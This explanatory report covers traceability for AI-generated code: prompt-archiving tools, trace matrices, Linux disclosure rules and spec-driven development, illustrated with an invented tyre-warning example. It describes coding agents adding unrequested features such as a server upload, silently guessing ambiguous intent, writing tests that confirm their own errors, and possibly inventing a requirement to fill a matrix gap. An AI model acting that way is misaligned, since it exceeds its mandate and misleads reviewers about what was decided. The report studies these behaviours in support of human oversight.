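# Tracing AI-generated code back to the human intent it was meant to implement

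## What is the intent behind a piece of code, and how does it get lost?

Software traceability is the practice of recording why each part of a program exists, including which request or rule it implements and which test checks it. Safety standards for aircraft and cars have long required such records. Many other teams did without them, partly because they could ask the programmer. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can now write working software from a sentence or two of plain English. Teams usually keep the code without those instructions, and they have no programmer to ask what it was meant to do.

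The amount of AI-generated code is growing quickly. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code that the developers then saved to the project. That share rose from below 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, which suggests they were early enthusiasts, so the share may well be lower among programmers in general.

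*Intent* is what the people who asked for the software wanted it to do, whether or not they wrote it down. A *prompt* is the natural-language instruction they give to a model, including later corrections in the same conversation. A *requirement* is a numbered, agreed statement of one thing the software must or must not do, and a *specification* is the full set of requirements, written in prose or in a formal language that a machine can check. A careful team turns intent into a prompt, the prompt into requirements, and the requirements into code and tests, but a hurried team can go straight from prompt to code.

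Code here means ordinary code, written in a language such as Python or C, which a person can read line by line. A machine-learning component, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, has no line that defines a pedestrian. Its behaviour comes from training data, and it runs inside the finished car. Many documents with "AI" and "certification" in their titles cover only such components, so they offer little to a team whose product contains conventional C generated by a language model.

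### A tyre warning, from wish to test

Consider an invented example. A team working on a car's dashboard software types one sentence to a coding agent: "Warn the driver when a tyre is low." The code that comes back shows a warning whenever a tyre's pressure falls below 192 kilopascals (kPa), which is 80% of a normal 240 kPa. When a sensor dies and sends nothing, the code treats the silence as a pressure of zero. It also uploads the readings to a server, which nobody asked for. Some time later the team sits down and agrees three requirements:

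- **R1:** warn when a valid reading stays below 192 kPa for 10 seconds.
- **R2:** clear the warning above 204 kPa.
- **R3:** show "sensor fault" after 30 seconds without a valid reading.

People who work on cars know that sensors fail and that a driver who gets a false alarm every week stops looking at the dashboard. The prompt included none of this, so the problem began before any code was written.

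Writing the requirements recovers some of the lost intent, but it can also turn a model's guess into an official requirement. The number 192 appeared first in the code. If the team copied it into R1 because it was already there, every later check of the code against R1 will confirm the guess. The requirements are also incomplete, since none of the three specifies what should happen to a low-pressure warning that is already showing when the sensor fails.

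A program can do less or more than its requirements specify. The tyre code does both. It warns immediately where R1 allows 10 seconds, has no "sensor fault" message, and sends data to a server that no requirement mentions.

Tests can then entrench the mistakes. If the agent writes its tests by reading its own code, one of them will simulate a dead sensor and expect a low-pressure warning, because that is what the code produces, and every test will pass. Tests that follow R1 to R3 faithfully would catch the dead-sensor mistake, but they could still miss the upload, since testing the warning doesn't require checking network activity.

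### One prompt, two programs

Even a prompt that looks more exact than the tyre prompt can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a user could reasonably want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical model answers with a one-line Python function that keeps the first copy of each number, so a user who wanted the second result gets a program that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

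Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. The article's remedy is to write a check that distinguishes the two readings. For the second reading, the check has two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 fails the first condition because 2 occurs twice in the input. But the list 4, 3, 1, 1 satisfies both conditions even though it scrambles the order and repeats the 1, so a precise formal statement can still fall short of what the user meant.

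The gap between intent and code is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that language models widen it, because they produce code faster than people can review it and because the code looks right even when it is wrong. Lahiri also argues that a model resolves ambiguity using statistical patterns in its training data, while a human developer draws on knowledge of the field and on conversation. This contrast is a little generous to human developers, who also guess, though they can often still say a month later that theyguessed.

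### Checking the code and checking the specification

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that the code meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification matches what people wanted. The tyre software could satisfy R1 and still fail drivers if 192 kPa is far too low for a car with five passengers and luggage.

Verification has many tools. Tests check a program on a finite number of inputs, runtime checks catch violations as the program runs, and mathematical proofs cover every possible input. All of them need a specification to check against, and there are far fewer tools for validating the specification itself. According to Lahiri, only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Tests and other stand-ins can help expose a bad specification, but somebody has to approve the tests.

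The same difficulty arises within a single test. After a program runs on some input, someone or something must decide whether the output is right. Testers call whatever makes that decision the *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the problem as distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect, and notes that a person must do this when there is no automated oracle. In the tyre example, suppose the sensor goes silent for 40 seconds and the code shows a low-pressure warning. The prompt doesn't specify whether that is correct, and two members of the team might disagree. Under R3 it is incorrect, because the driver should see "sensor fault" after 30 seconds of silence. An agreed requirement can therefore serve as an oracle where a prompt cannot, though only people can say whether R3 was a good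 idea.

### Following a requirement in both directions

*An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) gives the standard definition of requirements traceability, which is the ability "to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to use and later revision.

Forward tracing starts from a requirement. Someone takes R3 and looks for the function that shows "sensor fault" and the test that exercises it. If neither exists, the team has forgotten R3. Backward tracing starts from the code and asks what justifies it. The upload function traces back to no requirement. PPI's *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability* uses the old engineering term "gold plating" for work that no requirement calls for, and says that one purpose of backward tracing is to prevent it. Teams commonly record these links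 in a table called a traceability matrix.

Gotel and Finkelstein also divided a requirement's life into two stages, a distinction that matters a great deal for model-written code. In the first, before the requirement enters the specification, people say what they want, work through objections and agree on a wording. In the second, they design, code and test it. The link from R1 to a Python function belongs to the second stage, while the link from R1 back to the engineer who chose 192 kPa, and to the reason for the choice, belongs to the first.

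A year-long study surveyed, interviewed and observed more than 100 practitioners, and reviewed over 100 tools. The tools mostly helped with tracing requirements to code. Hardly any supported tracing requirements back to their human origins, where most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability arose. This evidence is thirty years old and rests largely on what practitioners reported, and the focus groups came from a single British company. However, *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024), which covers 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022, still finds much less research on tracing requirements to their human origins than on tracing them to code.

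In 1994, Gotel and Finkelstein considered development methods in which a machine automatically turns a formal specification into a program. Tracing the specification to the code would then be largely automatic, and the only serious problem left would be tracing the specification back to its human origins. Language models have automated writing the code but don't supply a formal specification, so a team that relies on them still has both tracing problems.

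### Why a stored prompt makes a poor requirement

Keeping the prompts is an obvious remedy and better than throwing them away, but even a perfect archive of them would be a bad specification. *Tracybot* (Khval, Albu and colleagues, 2026), a bachelor's thesis about a tool that keeps prompts, observes that they now play a role much like that of requirements, yet teams rarely treat them as something to trace.

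Most prompts leave out what a tester would need. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, sorted the contents of 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer only named the bug or the wanted feature, with at most some incidental context such as a link or a date. Only about 5% described the behaviour the developer wanted in place of a bug, or the reason for wanting a new feature. When Kim and colleagues gave seven models the same bug-fixing tasks with and without a statement of the desired behaviour, including it raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. Steps for reproducing the bug, which careful bug reports usually contain, made no measurable difference. For anyone who later wants to check the code, the omission is a bigger problem than the lower success rate, because an oracle needs the desired behaviour.

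Those were only the opening requests. Developers say more as they go along, so their intent ends up scattered across the conversation. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, users interrupted the agent or pushed back with corrections, rejections and reports of failure on about half of all prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. In command-line tools, the median session had five user messages, and the longest 5% had at least 59. A later message may cancel an earlier one. An instruction like "No, put it back the way it was" is clear when it is given but close to useless in an archive. To learn what the team finally wanted, a reviewer has to replay the whole exchange, including whatever was on the screen at the time.

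Tang and colleagues also examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of them, the agent had misread the request. In 44% of those misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the prompt and the agent had filled it with something plausible. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got a page that scrolls endlessly. In about 10% of all episodes, the agent did work beyond the request, like the upload in the tyre software example. A language model classified the episodes, and it agreed with human experts on causes 72% of the time, which was lower than on most other questions, so the 44% is approximate. The three studies also overlap, because Kim and colleagues took their prompts from the SWE-chat collection and Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of their sessions from it.

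The larger limitation is that developers only complain about errors they notice. If the agent guesses wrong and the developer never checks, the log looks the same as if the developer were satisfied. Agents also seldom draw attention to their guesses. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask questions, calls the worst case a "silent failure", in which the agent ignores an ambiguity and writes code based on the most likely assumption. For instance, an agent told to "clean up" a table of data deletes every row with a missing value.

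Asking the model several times can fail to catch these guesses, because its programs may all be wrong in the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three models on 378 short Python exercises, in versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They drew ten programs per exercise from each model and ran them on the same inputs. On 23% to 55% of the exercises, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. With the original wording, this happened about one time in ten. One exercise called for the maximum of a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

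Nobody could reliably satisfy a contradictory description, and "wrong" here means different from an intention that the prompt no longer contained. The exercises were also tiny, and stronger models have appeared since. The agreement among the ten programs is what matters for oversight, because a team that took it as a sign of a clear prompt would have been misled on a large share of these tasks.

Models often guess unstated requirements correctly, which makes the habit of leaving them out hard to break. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met requirements omitted from the prompt almost perfectly in 41% of cases. The figure fell to 23% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the question of what to do if the sensor is dead. When a new version replaced the model, performance was also nearly twice as likely to drop sharply on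 unstated requirements as on stated ones. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and its prompts mostly steered chatbots and text generators inside products, so the percentages do not carry over to coding agents, but the fragility probably does, at least in part. A team that regenerates its tyre software from the same stored prompt with next year's model may get a different threshold that fits the prompt equally well.

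These problems become harder to fix over time. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses "intent debt" to mean the goals, constraints and reasons that a team never documented. It describes a student team that built quickly with AI tools but stalled in week eight, when small changes kept breaking things and no member could explain why the system was built the way it was. This is one anecdote, and student projects also stalled before language models existed. Storey advises recording intent when a decision is made, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. For the tyre team, that moment came when somebody, or the model, settled on 192 kPa. A year later, the code and R1 both contain that number, but it is no longer possible to tell from either whether anyone chose it.

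## Can teams keep the prompts, and what would the record show?

If the tyre team had kept its conversation with the agent, a reviewer could look up where the number 192 came from. Whether the conversation still exists depends mostly on which tool the developer used. A chat in a web browser stays in the developer's account with the AI company until someone deletes it. A coding agent usually writes a log to the developer's own computer, where colleagues can't see it, and the log is lost if the laptop is. Some developers keep no record, while others paste the prompt or a summary of it into the pull request, the page where colleagues review a proposed change before it joins the project.

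Many projects keep their standing instructions for coding agents in files with names such as AGENTS.md. These files sit beside the code and contain general rules, for example which command runs the tests. They survive because teams store them like any other file, but a rule that applies to every task can't explain why a particular function exists.

Teams often have no record even that a model helped. Khval and colleagues cite Kraishan's 2025 study of open-source projects, *The AI Attribution Paradox*, in which most developers acknowledged using AI in some way but few credited it with generating code. They also cite research suggesting that developers under-report their use of AI because of how it looks to others. A record that relies on developers to disclose their AI use will therefore have gaps.

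### Labels in commit messages

Most teams store their code in Git, which keeps every saved version of a project. Each saved set of changes is called a *commit* and has a message in which the developer explains the change. The simplest record is a one-line label in that message, which a team can agree to add whenever a model helped.

The Linux kernel project changed its rule for disclosing AI assistance twice in 2026. At first, contributors had to name the agent and exact model version on an "Assisted-by" line. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that this gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. The label became "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). In a reply on the mailing list, Ryabitsev (2026) suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code generation or tests. That would have given reviewers more information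 than a model name, but the rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* did not include it.

In October the maintainers went further. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes a report by the news site LWN that the AI tag requirement "will be removed", although maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created". Contributors would put this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of changes. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) treated the change as settled, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) called it a proposal. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change if LWN's account is right, since reviewers still want the information.

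Moving the information from the commit message to the cover letter makes it harder to find later. The commit message stays with the code for as long as the project exists, but someone investigating a fault years later would have to search an email archive for the cover letter. LPAR fairly objects that it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced a given defect. But the label "Assisted-by: LLM" was never much help in tracing intent, because it doesn't show what anyone asked the model to do.

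The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests that contributors can be more transparent by including their prompts if one or a few produced most of the code, or by summarising them after a longer session. This is only advice, but the project does require that a human add the "Signed-off-by" line, review all the generated code and take responsibility for it.

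### Linking lines to conversations

A label covers a whole commit. To connect a single line of code to the conversation behind it, a tool has to record the agent's edits as they happen.

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, does this by saving the files immediately before and after each edit by an agent. It attributes the difference between the two versions to the agent and everything else to the human. When the developer commits, Git AI uses these records to list where the lines came from, for example that lines 1 to 8 of a file came from one session and line 9 from another. It attaches the list to the commit as a *Git note*, a piece of text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering it. The note also includes the names of the agent, the model and the human author, and an address for the full conversation.

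The conversation itself stays outside Git. Individual developers keep it in a database on their own machine, and teams can use a shared store. According to *git-ai*, Git AI's introductory page, this keeps the repository small and free of sensitive information. If someone empties the store, however, the note will still show that a model wrote line 9, but nobody will be able to find out why.

Entire's competing tool keeps the conversation in Git. For each commit, it saves a *checkpoint* with the prompts, the transcript and the agent's tool use, and adds the checkpoint's ID to the commit message. It stores the checkpoints on a separate branch, a parallel line of history, so they don't clutter the code. Scarlett (2026) explains on the company's blog that once a developer uploads the checkpoints to a shared server, teammates can read how a change came about. They can also read anything confidential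 that remains in the transcript.

Several tools do similar work, so a common format would help. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft of one, from a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Each record lists ranges of lines and marks them as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To find the origin of line 50, a reviewer uses Git to find the commit that last touched it, then looks in that commit's record for the range that contains the line. A link to the conversation is optional, so a team could follow the format fully and preserve nothing about what anyone wanted. The shortest valid example has only a version number, an ID, a time and the information that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a certain file.

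### Tracybot

Tracybot, the student project from the University of Gothenburg, shows reviewers the prompts themselves. It works with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and with the editor VS Code. Like Git AI, it takes snapshots around each of the agent's edits, but it stores them as hidden commits. When the developer commits, Tracybot attaches a note that connects the visible commit to the hidden ones. A reviewer can open a panel called "AI Blame", click a highlighted line and read the prompts that led to it.

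Tracybot's best idea is to save the planning prompts together with the build prompt that follows them, in a bundle that Khval and colleagues call a *Tasklet*. In OpenCode, a developer typically discusses a change in planning mode and then switches to build mode, where the agent edits the files. The last prompt before the edit may be just "go ahead", so a tool that saved only that prompt would lose the developer's request.

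Attributing a line is harder when both a person and a model have worked on it. Tracybot compares the old and new text using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many word sequences two texts share. If the texts are similar enough, the earlier author keeps the credit. This works well when an edit only tidies spacing, but code with similar text can behave very differently. Suppose an engineer changes a threshold from 192 to 180 in the middle of a long block of code. Nearly all the text stays the same, so Tracybot might still credit the threshold to the model even though a person chose the new value.

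Seven people attended a demonstration of Tracybot and discussed it, and 24 people, mostly students, answered a survey. Seventeen found the interface intuitive, and 21 thought Tasklets represented the developer's intent clearly. In every example except one, over 83% agreed with the tool's decisions about authorship. But the survey showed them screenshots, and the researchers never observed anyone using the tool. The survey results show that people like the idea, but not whether reading the prompts helps a reviewer catch mistakes.

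Such a tool would also miss much of the AI use reported in the survey. Of the 24 respondents, 22 used chat assistants and only 15 used coding agents, but Tracybot records only what happens in OpenCode. If a developer pastes a function from a chat window into the file, Tracybot will treat it as human work. Git AI has the same weakness, since it credits the human with any change that no supported agent reported.

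### What happens to the links when code changes

Developers often rewrite a project's history before sharing it. They *amend* a commit to correct it, *squash* several commits into one, or *rebase* their work, which means replaying it on top of colleagues' newer changes. All of these create new commits. Git identifies each commit by a hash calculated from its contents, so the new commits have new hashes, and notes filed under the old hashes are not automatically transferred to them.

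| Link | After an amend or rebase | After a squash | After someone edits or moves the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or checkpoint ID in the commit message | Normally stays in the message | Survives if the developer keeps it in the combined message | Git points to the newer commit, which may have no label |
| Git AI note | Git AI writes a new note | Git AI merges the notes | Moving a file with the command `git mv` is a known gap |
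| Tracybot note | Tracybot writes a new note | Tracybot merges the histories | The link survives small edits, but a person's major rewrite ends the model's credit |
| Agent Trace record | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | An optional fingerprint can find moved text if nobody has changed it |

After a history rewrite, Git AI usually repairs its notes within a tenth of a second. Khval and colleagues added similar repairs to Tracybot after their tests showed that rewriting history could corrupt its records. Both repairs work only if the software is running where the history is rewritten. Cursor leaves it to whoever implements the format to decide how to handle rebases, and hopes good practice will emerge.

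Ordinary maintenance can break a link just as easily. Suppose a colleague runs a program that re-indents the tyre code. Git now lists the re-indenting commit as the last to change every line, so a reviewer looking for the original conversation starts from the wrong commit. Agent Trace's fingerprint may not help, because changing even a few spaces can change it. The conversation still exists, but the reviewer has to work back through older versions of the code to find it.

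### Is the prompt the real source code?

Sean Grove of OpenAI argued in a 2025 talk, "The New Code", that teams using language models keep the wrong thing when they save the generated code and throw away the instructions. Grove compared this to shredding source code and carefully storing the executable file. Programmers normally keep the source and treat the executable as disposable, because a program called a compiler can always produce another from the source. Grove wanted the lasting product to be a written specification, which people discuss and revise, and from which models generate the code.

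The usual reply is that a model, unlike a compiler, can write different code from the same prompt on two runs. A compiler follows fixed rules, so the same source with the same settings produces programs that behave the same way.

That reply doesn't settle the matter. Variation between runs would be harmless if the specification covered everything the team cared about, because any program that met it would be acceptable. The tyre prompt falls far short of that. If the team kept only that sentence and deleted the code, it would lose the threshold. Even R1 to R3 leave a gap that the code has to fill. Grove makes a good case for writing and maintaining a specification, but the case for treating the code as disposable is much weaker, because the code contains decisions that nobody has written down elsewhere.

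### Why teams delete prompts

The best reason to delete prompts is that people put things in them that they shouldn't share. A developer fixing a bug may paste in a password or a customer's details. Tools can make this worse by collecting too much. In testing, Khval and colleagues found that Tracybot could copy sensitive files that Git was set to ignore, and they had to add a filter. The team version of Git AI removes secrets and personal information from transcripts and controls who can read them.

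The volume of stored prompts is a smaller problem. One participant in the Tracybot study worried that years of prompts would slow down automated testing, because the test server repeatedly downloads the whole project. Others feared that managers would use the records to monitor staff. Monitoring would also make the records less complete, because developers who expect their boss to read their prompts have a reason to use a chat window that no tool records.

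Under its AI policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) keeps generative AI prompts and outputs for seven days and then destroys them automatically. The policy gives no reason for choosing seven days. Its header is dated August 26, 2026, but its effective date is written as "JULY XX, 2026".

The rule covers only the department's employees and contractors when they use AI on the department's own systems. It doesn't apply to AI that regulated companies use or develop, so it doesn't limit aircraft manufacturers, even though the Federal Aviation Administration is part of the department. The policy also exempts national security systems and most research, and offices with a compelling business reason can request a temporary waiver.

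Official records can last longer than a week, because department staff must move them out of the AI tool and into an approved record-keeping system, where the normal retention periods apply. How material is treated depends on its business function, regardless of whether AI produced it. Staff could therefore keep a requirement agreed during a chat for years, if somebody recognised its importance within seven days. This has some merit, since a short record of a decision is more useful than a long transcript that nobody will read. But people often discover what mattered only when something goes wrong, and by then the rest of the conversation has been deleted.

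### What a stored conversation can settle

With a complete log, a reviewer could find out where the 192 kPa figure came from by searching for its first appearance. If an engineer typed it first, a person chose it, and the surrounding messages may explain why. If it appears in the agent's code but in no user message, the model supplied it. The reviewer could also use the log to confirm that nobody asked for the upload to a server, but somebody would first have to notice the upload in the code.

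The most valuable part of such a log is the developer's reasons, because they seldom appear in the code. Git AI gives an example from its own development. An agent that could read the old transcript attributed an unusual design to the developer's instruction not to delay the program's exit while sending usage data. An agent with only the code described how the parts fitted together but couldn't give the reason. The company picked the example to promote its product, and a model wrote both answers, so a careful reviewer would still check the developer's own words.

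GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) notes that a commit's author field is plain text, so anyone with permission to change the project can enter any name. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, now records which logged-in account uploaded each commit. This makes forgery harder, but the person who uploads a commit isn't always the person who wrote the prompt.

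Even a complete log doesn't show that the code does what was requested. An agent may report in the transcript that every test passed, but it also wrote the code, and perhaps the tests. To check R3, someone has to disconnect the sensor, or simulate doing so, and watch the dashboard.

The log also can't show that the request was right. It can prove that an engineer asked for a warning at 192 kPa on a particular afternoon and that nobody objected, but not that 192 kPa was a safe threshold, which the engineer may never have checked.

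## How does a traceability matrix work when a model writes the code?

A team can build a traceability matrix even if it has lost every prompt. The matrix starts from the agreed requirements and lists the functions that implement each one and the tests that check it. Suppose the tyre team gives R1 to R3 to its coding agent and asks it to bring the existing code into line. The agent adds the missing functions and writes some tests, and the team lists the result:

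| Requirement | Function | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R1: warn when a valid reading stays below 192 kPa for 10 seconds | `check_pressure` | `test_low_warning` |
| R2: clear the warning above 204 kPa | `clear_warning` | `test_warning_clears` |
| R3: show "sensor fault" after 30 seconds without a valid reading | `show_sensor_fault` | none |
| none | `upload_readings` | none |

Read forwards, the matrix traces R1 and R2 each to a function and then to a test. R3 has a function but no test. Nobody has tested what the dashboard does when a sensor dies, which the first version of the code got wrong. Read backwards, the matrix traces `upload_readings` to no requirement. The function works and all the tests pass, so without the matrix the team would have had little reason to look at it.

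The team now has to either delete the upload function or have someone decide that the company wants the data and write a fourth requirement. The blank will also disappear if the team asks the agent to complete the matrix and the agent writes "R4: upload pressure readings to the server". The table then looks finished although no person has decided whether the company wants the data, and the same may have happened with 192 kPa.

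Some blanks are harmless. If the agent averages three readings to smooth out a noisy signal, none of R1 to R3 requires that, but it may be sensible engineering. The team can record it as a *derived requirement*, which is one that arises during design and does not follow directly from a requirement above it, and link the averaging function to it. Somebody should still review it, because averaging makes the software slower to detect a low tyre.

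Real matrices are also less tidy than this one. R1 applies only to valid readings, so a function that checks whether a reading is valid would belong in the rows for both R1 and R3. A large product can have thousands of requirements, and teams keep the links in spreadsheets or in specialised tools such as IBM's DOORS.

### A complete row can still be wrong

The row for R1 has no gaps, but suppose `check_pressure` still warns without waiting 10 seconds, as the original code did. The agent's test would pass anyway, because it sets the pressure to 180 kPa, waits 15 seconds and checks that the warning is on. A test that held the pressure at 180 kPa for only five seconds and expected no warning would fail, but the matrix doesn't record how good a test is.

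Each link in the matrix records a claim, in this case that `check_pressure` implements R1. To check that claim, a person has to compare the function with the requirement or run a test that incorrect code would fail. If a coding agent writes the function, the test and the matrix, all three can rest on the same misreading of R1.

The matrix makes missing and unrequested work easy to find, but it doesn't help find incorrect work that is linked to a requirement.

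### Evidence that links help

The best evidence that trace links help comes from a controlled experiment by Mäder and Egyed (2015), *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*. They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects and provided trace links for half of the tasks. With links, people finished a task 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

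The participants sketched their solutions on paper because the researchers wanted to measure problem-solving, not programming skill. The result is therefore more relevant to model-written code than its age suggests. When a coding agent writes most of a team's code, somebody still has to find the right part of an unfamiliar program and understand why it is there.

*The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a follow-up study of medium and large open-source projects. For each component, researchers measured how well the existing links supported a particular development activity and compared that with the number of defects. They found a significant effect on the defect rate, and Mäder concludes that traceability improves quality. The earlier experiment supports that conclusion better than the follow-up does, because developers who keep their links in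 order may also be careful in other ways.

Both studies looked at the presence of links, but neither measured how people perform when links are false. People with false links might do worse than people with none, because an engineer who trusts a link to the wrong function will spend time in the wrong file.

### How links decay

Suppose the team changes the delay in R1 from 10 seconds to 15. The matrix still links R1 to `check_pressure`, which now implements the old rule. Or suppose the agent splits `check_pressure` into two functions while reorganising the code. The matrix then names a function that no longer exists. Neither change produces an error message, because only the people who maintain the spreadsheet and the program connect the two.

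*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes how traceability links gradually decay as any software evolves, and adds that people make mistakes when they create links, often without anyone noticing. Some tools mark a link as "suspect" whenever the item at either end changes, but *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) reports that keeping links up to date still takes a lot of manual work. This work was already a burden when people wrote the code, and an agent that rewrites a module in an afternoon can make every link to that module suspect at once.

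Some companies never had traceability links. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a project in which researchers set out to help a large telecommunications company with its software quality. They soon found that the basic links between requirements and test cases were missing, which prevented them from implementing their solution.

Cost is the usual explanation for poor tracing. Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, surveyed 55 practitioners, most of them in Europe, and interviewed 14. Of those surveyed, 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle to better tracing, but only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Most of the work was manual. One product owner kept requirements on cards in Trello, a web tool for organising tasks, and linked them by copying the address of one card into another. Another said that those who benefit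 are mostly "not the people who pay the costs". For example, a developer has to create a link that may help a support engineer two years later.

Unplanned work is the hardest to trace. The product owner with the Trello cards said that planned features were fairly easy to trace back, but things that "popped up" because something needed fixing had "zero traceability". Much of what people ask a coding agent to do is unplanned in this way.

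### Links made for the auditor

Some teams trace because they have to. In the survey by Ruiz and colleagues, 23 of the 47 respondents who traced at least sometimes gave a mandate as a reason. The share was higher among people working on safety-critical systems (11 of 17) than among the rest (12 of 30), though with so few people the difference could be chance. Expected benefits were the most common reason, at 57%, but the figure was 80% in a comparable survey from 2013. A project manager in the car industry said that managers might say nothing at first if a team skipped traceability, but that the safety assessment would reveal the gap if the system was highly safety-critical.

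A team that creates trace links for an assessor has an incentive to do it late and to do as little as the assessor will accept. Practitioners told Cleland-Huang that they often added traceability as an afterthought, mainly for compliance. Cleland-Huang partly blames the certifying bodies, which ask for links between nearly every pair of document types and give only weak reasons for them. Manufacturers deliver some of the links, the certifiers tend to accept that, and the next manufacturer learns how many links are enough.

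The clearest record of the result comes from medical devices. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the traceability information in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to judge the products' safety in good time. According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, every submission showed some attempt to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all had serious deficiencies. Links were missing, duplicated or at the wrong level of detail, and it was often very difficult to see why a link existed. A later analysis of seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries found similar problems.

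A matrix's level of detail affects what it can show. If the tyre team's matrix listed files instead of functions, and all four functions were in one file, that file would have links to R1, R2 and R3. Those links would all be correct, but the matrix would not show the upload.

Ten submissions are a small sample, and the study is more than a decade old. A language model also removes much of the work that practitioners complained about, since it can draft a matrix for a whole project in minutes. But the medical-device reviewers had both missing links and links that nobody could explain, and a model can produce inexplicable links just as quickly.

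### Writing the specification first

In *spec-driven development*, teams try to create the links before the code exists. They write and review a specification, usually with an agent's help, and the agent then generates code from it. This is close to what Grove proposed in "The New Code", except that teams normally keep the code as well.

GitHub's Spec Kit is one framework for working this way. The agent uses a specification containing user stories, numbered requirements and acceptance scenarios to make a plan and a list of tasks. According to *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026), Spec Kit keeps these documents consistent with one another, but the chain of references ends when the agent starts writing code. A reviewer could trace requirement R3 to a task called "add sensor fault message" but would then have to find the function without a reference to it.

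OpenSpec goes further. After the agent has written the code, a separate file records which ranges of lines belong to which part of the specification, so the code itself contains no references. Like any record based on line numbers, these links become wrong when someone inserts lines higher up in the file. Kiro, Amazon's code editor for spec-driven work, also has the agent produce requirements, a design and a task list before any code, but Panda did not test it.

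traceSDD, the framework Panda favours, puts the links in the code. The agent must end every substantive line with a comment that cites a numbered requirement. For the tyre software, each line of `show_sensor_fault` would end with a comment containing "R3". Anyone can then find all the code for R3 with a text search, and a line keeps its citation when it moves.

### Testing whether citations catch unrequested code

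Panda compared four conditions. In the first, the agent received a numbered specification and had to cite it on every line. In the second, it received the same specification but wrote no citations, which isolates the effect of citing. The other two used the formats of Spec Kit and OpenSpec. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 20 programming tasks, and GLM-5-turbo, a Chinese model, did another 50. The models made three fresh attempts at each task under each condition, producing 840 Python programs that ranged from an email validator to small systems of several files.

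To measure how well citations expose unrequested code, Panda deliberately added three kinds of it to programs: functions that no requirement called for, imports of outside code that the specification did not authorise, and needless optimisations such as caching. None of these additions broke anything, so the programs still passed all their tests.

The check finds requirement numbers that are cited in the code but missing from the specification. If *S* is the set of numbers in the specification and *C* is the set cited in the code, the check reports the difference *C* \ *S*. For example, if the tyre team's specification contains R1, R2 and R3 and the upload function cites R9, the check reports R9. The opposite difference, *S* \ *C*, would list requirements that no code cites.

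When the code included citations, the check caught 86.4% of the planted additions in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's, with no false alarms. It caught none under the other three conditions, but this follows from the design, because their code contains no citations to check. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenSpec, whose separate file could in principle be searched for lines that belong to no part of the specification.

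The detection rates depend on what the planted code cited. Panda gave the additions numbers such as REQ-099.1.1, which appeared in no specification, and the check searches for exactly such numbers. The additions it missed in Claude's programs were mostly lines with no citation, which lowered the detection rate to between 20% and 67% on four tasks. Panda recommends a second check for lines without citations, which would catch them.

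It would not close the larger one. Suppose the upload function cites R1 because it handles pressure readings. *C* is then R1, R2 and R3, the same as *S*, so the first check finds no mismatch. Every line has a citation, so the second check passes too. The study included no planted code that falsely cites a real requirement, so it provides no evidence that anyone would catch a false citation.

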